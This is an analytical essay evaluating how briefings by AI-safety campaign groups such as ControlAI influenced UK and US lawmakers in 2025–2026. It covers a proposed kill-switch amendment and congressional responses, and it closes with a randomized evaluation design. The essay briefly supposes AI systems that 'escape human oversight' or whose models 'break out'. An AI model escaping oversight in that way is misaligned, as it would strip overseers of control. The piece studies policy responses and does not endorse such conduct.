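Two newer studies suggest that the format and the office's routines matter as much as the evidence. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell (2024) asked US federal employees to value programs of different sizes, and found that the values rose much less than the programs' impact. Showing two programs side by side made the employees more sensitive to differences in impact. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 American cities that had run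 73 trials of better-worded letters and messages. The cities adopted the new version in 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence hardly predicted which ones. Cities mostly kept changes to letters they were already sending.

### Do the results apply to AI?

None of these trials dealt with AI, and there seems to be no published trial of briefing officials about it. The Brazilian letters were also easy to adopt, because they were cheap, a mayor could order them without a vote, earlier trials had measured their effect and nobody was lobbying against them. A researcher who asks a member of Congress to send one letter is in a similar position, but one who asks for a ban on superintelligence has no trials of bans to cite, needs hundreds of other people to agree and faces opposition from some of the richest companies in the world.

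Studies of how policymakers respond to evidence on contested subjects disagree. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee found that the American state and local policymakers he surveyed moved toward expert findings even when the findings were awkward for their own party. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues had 954 Danish politicians interpret figures on public and private services. They report that politicians misread figures that contradicted their views, and that giving them more evidence made this worse. Lee's respondents were reading established findings, and there are none on extinction from AI, so the Danish result is probably the better guide to an official who has already taken a side. Many officials haven't taken a side yet, which is a reason to brief them early.

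When a briefing makes a small request that an official can grant alone, a sensible first guess is that it raises the chance of the official doing so by 10 percentage points, the figure from Brazil. Nothing in the trials justifies expecting a single briefing to produce a contested law.

### ControlAI's numbers

ControlAI has published more about its results than any other group that briefs lawmakers on AI. In May 2025 it reported that about one in three of the British lawmakers it had met supported its campaign. Andrea (2026), writing for the group the following March, put the figure at about one in two. In their assessment, lgonza and a co-author count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings, and give a conversion rate of 48.5 percent.

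Dividing the 125 supporters by the 160 meetings gives 78 percent, which overstates how often a signature followed a meeting, because some of the 125 signed by email without ever having a meeting or had already signed when theirs began. The 48.5 percent figure covers only politicians who weren't supporters before they met ControlAI. If all 160 meetings were with such politicians, about 78 of them signed afterwards, and the other 47 supporters came by another route. This estimate is rough, since some meetings may have been second meetings with the same politician. By lgonza's estimate, emails from ControlAI's subscribers account for perhaps 5 to 10 of the 47.

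The figure can just as easily be too low. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers, including more than 100 in Canada and Germany, and had more than 110 British supporters. Dividing 110 by 279 gives 39 percent, which understates the British rate because it counts the Canadians and Germans.

The rise from a third to almost a half is larger than it looks, because both figures are running totals. A third of the first 70 or so lawmakers is about 23 supporters. To reach 78 out of 160, ControlAI would have had to win 55 of the next 90, or about 61 percent. The totals don't show why the share rose. García Martínez's pitch may have improved, lawmakers briefed in early 2025 may have signed months later, the news may have made everyone more worried, or having 50 colleagues on the list may have reassured others.

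The rate also depends on which lawmakers agree to meet. Those who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. If 100 accept and 48 sign, but 20 of those would have signed had ControlAI only sent them the statement, the meetings changed what 28 people did. The 20 is invented, but the real number is unlikely to be zero, since dozens of lawmakers apparently signed without a meeting.

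A signature also reveals little about the signer's beliefs. The statement first says that prominent people have called for reducing the risk of extinction, which is true whether or not they are right. It then praises specialized AI but warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It ends by saying Britain can manage the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign mainly to remind the government of it.

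ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The hearings were public, and the committee's clerk would know who suggested them. Two of ControlAI's staff were among the witnesses, so the group had some part in them.

### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment was at or near the fastest. That depends on whom they count. The 125 include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the 93 at Westminster are split almost equally between MPs and peers. ControlAI therefore had about 46 MPs after 16 months. The table gives yearly averages worked out from the assessment's own figures for the three campaigns closest to it.

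| Campaign | What it wanted | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on leaving the EU | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 118 | 118 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI signed up supporters no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. The comparison also uses ControlAI's first 16 months but Zero Hour's first five and a half years. Campaigns often sign up willing supporters early and slow down later, so the fair comparison would be with Zero Hour's first 16 months.

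However, the other campaigns had their own advantages. Boris Johnson backed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and polls already showed 61 percent of the public in favor. The Big Ask had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and its 412 MPs had only signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. ControlAI started with no contacts, on a subject few MPs had thought about. But a new subject also has advantages, since no party has a position to defend and hardly anyone is organizing against it. lgonza also writes that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, although the assessment itself lists three people working on Parliament for ControlAI and only one or two for Zero Hour.

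All eight campaigns are well known and had some success, so the comparison can't show how often a campaign gathers signatures and then achieves nothing. It also counts signatures, while the Big Ask is famous for the climate bill that the government announced 18 months after the campaign's launch and that became law two years later.

Other groups were also trying to influence the same politicians. PauseAI helped with the Commons debate of December 2025, and PauseAI UK (2026) reported in evidence to Parliament that it had also coordinated a letter signed by more than 60 politicians. If an MP met both groups and then spoke in the debate, each group could count the speech as its own result.

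### What became of the kill-switch amendment

ControlAI's supporters produced their most concrete result in March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause, reprinted in full in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system running in one, in an emergency that threatened lives, essential services or national security. It would have required data centers to install the necessary equipment and practice using it. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of any order, and every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI."

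ControlAI clearly influenced the clause's text. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes working with Sobel on the proposal, and the clause uses the group's own description of superintelligence as AI that could "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the clause's backers included a former Conservative science minister.

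The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June. Sobel said he wouldn't push it to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. The minister replied that the bill already allowed the government to give orders to regulated organizations when a threat to their systems endangers national security. According to Hansard (2026), such an order could require an organization to stop using an AI model and isolate it. That covers part of what Sobel wanted, but not the equipment, the drills or the reports on superintelligence.

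MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected all of them, by between 84 and 178 votes (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). NC12 would almost certainly have lost too. By withdrawing it, Sobel avoided a defeat and kept the minister's goodwill, but a vote would have shown how many of ControlAI's signatories would oppose their own party leaders over AI.

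The idea came back in September, after the summer's incidents, when members of the Lords called for a kill switch (Fadilpašić (2026), *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). About a week later the government rejected it, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot (2026), *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Sobel had meanwhile introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had written. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government answered that the bill wasn't the right approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this kind rarely become law, because they get little time in Parliament and usually lack the government's support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers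 seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

The letter is still informative, because asking a prime minister to ban something is a bigger commitment than signing a general statement about regulation. If most of the letter's 70 signatories had also signed the earlier statement, ControlAI's support is firmer than the statement alone could show. A quick comparison of the two lists would show whether they had.

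Then, on 12 October, the government announced that it would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks, including ways to report near misses (HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). A week later it proposed its own amendment, meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The detailed rules will follow consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

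ControlAI could fairly point out that the government refused to add AI powers to this bill in June and then proposed some in October. But the new powers cover inspection and learning from incidents, which is closer to Amendment 6, a different proposal from June that would have sent data on AI incidents in critical infrastructure to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Amendment 6 referred to "autonomous or adaptive systems," and PauseAI UK had warned about "autonomous and adaptive systems" in its January evidence. This similarity is weak evidence that the campaign group influenced the amendment, because the British government has defined AI by its autonomy and adaptivity since 2023. Shared wording is good evidence of influence only when the wording is unusual, as it was in NC12.

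The most likely explanation for October is that the summer's incidents changed ministers' minds about whether to act, and that they already knew from the June debate that AI powers could be added to this bill. The department's internal emails could confirm or refute this. Without them, NC12 counts as a public act that ControlAI helped to cause, and NC12's effect on the government's decision is unknown.

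### September in Washington

A case in Washington tested how far a bill can get on attention alone. On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives."

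The next day, Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal AI agency, Representative Anna Paulina Luna for a special session of Congress, and Senator Chris Van Hollen for urgent talks with China. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties had new proposals. On 10 September, the news site Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Senate Republican leader John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), people who knew about the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for the bill.

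Congress returned on 14 September, and the House had four working days before members left to campaign. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, warned that an emergency session on AI would lose the race to China. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that the senators hadn't published any text and that no House bill was close to passing. That week Geoffrey Hinton briefed members behind closed doors. When someone asked how long they had to act, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." The House then adjourned while regulation was stalled in the Senate, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

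No statute came out of it. That is little evidence of whether Hinton was persuasive, since even a popular bill seldom passes both chambers in four days. Nobody seems to have asked the members who heard him what they believed before and after. The actions that did follow were ones a member can take alone, such as letters, speeches and invitations. Hawley's investigation went further, because OpenAI had to answer 16 questions by 1 October or explain why not.

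The executive branch acted faster. Within a month of Coxon's resignation, six companies had signed the White House accord and Trump had named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. But neither the accord nor the Force has any legal authority, so by December the alarm that autumn had led to little that would bind a company.

January will be a better test. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu want a House committee devoted to AI, with subpoena power, and Democrats will then have the votes to create one. The obstacle is other Democrats, whose committees would lose some control over AI.

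### What briefings contributed and what events did

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran released their bill on shutting down dangerous models days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, as Politico noted, and that disclosure seems to have decided the timing. Coxon's letter probably had more effect in a day than most campaigns have in a year.

But nobody writes a bill like Lieu's from scratch in a few days, so some of the work was probably already done. The same goes for Sanders's ban, which came before Coxon resigned. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives an account of this that is familiar to political scientists. A crisis briefly opens a window for new policy, and officials turn to proposals that specialists have prepared and discussed for years. On that account, briefings affect which proposal is ready when the window opens.

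It doesn't follow that any particular group's briefings mattered. ControlAI is among the supporters of Lieu's bill, but Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction before the group began briefing lawmakers. lgonza's assessment describes him as the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed it. ControlAI may have helped with the bill, but it can't have persuaded him of the danger. Foster, a physicist, had led a congressional task force on AI years before he tried out the demonstrations at the Capitol in February 2025, so they may not have been what led him to propose his committee.

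Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, claimed in September that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. He may be right, even though people have been seeking meetings in Washington since 2023. By May 2026 ControlAI had met staff at more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members, about 3 percent of Congress, and Akash Wasil had met two members.

Those 90 offices could be used to test whether briefings prepare people for a crisis. If they do, offices that ControlAI briefed before July should have responded sooner, or with more specific proposals, than unbriefed offices with the same party and committee seats. A gap would only be suggestive, because ControlAI's list presumably includes offices that were already interested. If there were no gap, it would be hard to argue that the briefings had prepared anyone.

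An evaluator should also look for harm. Cruz called AI's dangers "scary stuff" on television, but he and David Sacks also shared posts that questioned whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own. If visible campaigning makes officials suspect that an honest warning is part of a plan, the campaigning has done harm that a count of supporters won't show.

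### An evaluation that a small group could run

Suppose a group of three people wants to brief 60 congressional offices in 2027 and has time for about ten a month. It has to brief some offices before others, so it may as well choose the order at random.

1. Before sending any emails, the group writes down its request, for example that the member send the letter to the testing center, and the date on which it will check the results.
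2. It sorts the 60 offices into pairs with the same party and similar committee seats, then tosses a coin for each pair. The winner gets an invitation in January and the other in May.
3. In late April, someone who doesn't know which offices were in which group searches for letters, bills, speeches and hearing questions on the subject.
4. The group compares all 30 offices it invited with all 30 that were waiting, including the ones that never replied.

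The last step is the one that campaigners most often skip. With invented results, it might turn out like this:

| | Invited in January | Waiting until May |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 30 | 30 |
| Held a meeting | 15 | 0 |
| Sent the letter | 6 | 2 |

The invitations raised the share of offices that sent a letter from 7 percent, the rate among the waiting offices, to 20 percent, a gain of 13 percentage points. Only half the invited offices agreed to meet, so the gain per meeting is about twice that, or 27 points, assuming that an invitation has no effect unless it leads to a meeting. If all six letters came from offices that held a meeting, 40 percent of the offices the group met did what it asked, but that figure overstates the effect of the meetings because two of the waiting offices sent a letter without being invited.

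Even the 13-point gain is uncertain. With 30 offices in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 30, so the briefings may have done nothing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect like the one in Brazil, such as a rise from 30 to 40 percent, the test would need about 350 offices in each group, and Congress has only 535 members. Small organizations that make the same request in the same way could combine their results, or repeat the test in state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members in total.

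The coin toss also keeps outside events from biasing the result. If another company's models break out in March, both halves of the list will read about it. Staffers in the two halves may still talk to each other, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. If the group learns of something urgent, it should tell everyone immediately, even though this spoils the experiment.

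Beliefs are harder to measure, because staffers may say a meeting was useful just to be polite. A factual question works better. In April, the group could ask every office whether the government can block the release of a model that fails its tests, and compare how many in each half answer correctly. A volunteer the offices haven't met should ask the question and say that the answers are for an evaluation.

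Briefings will change too few decisions for a count to be useful, so the group should pick the one or two decisions it most wants to claim credit for and investigate them skeptically. It should find out who first suggested the idea, when the first draft appeared and whose wording is in the final version. It can ask the staffer "What would your office have done if we had never met?" and ask the same of someone who opposed the decision and has no reason to flatter the group. Before asking, each member of the group should write down how likely they think it is that the decision would have happened anyway. If they all write 80 percent, the group shouldn't tell its donors that it changed the law.
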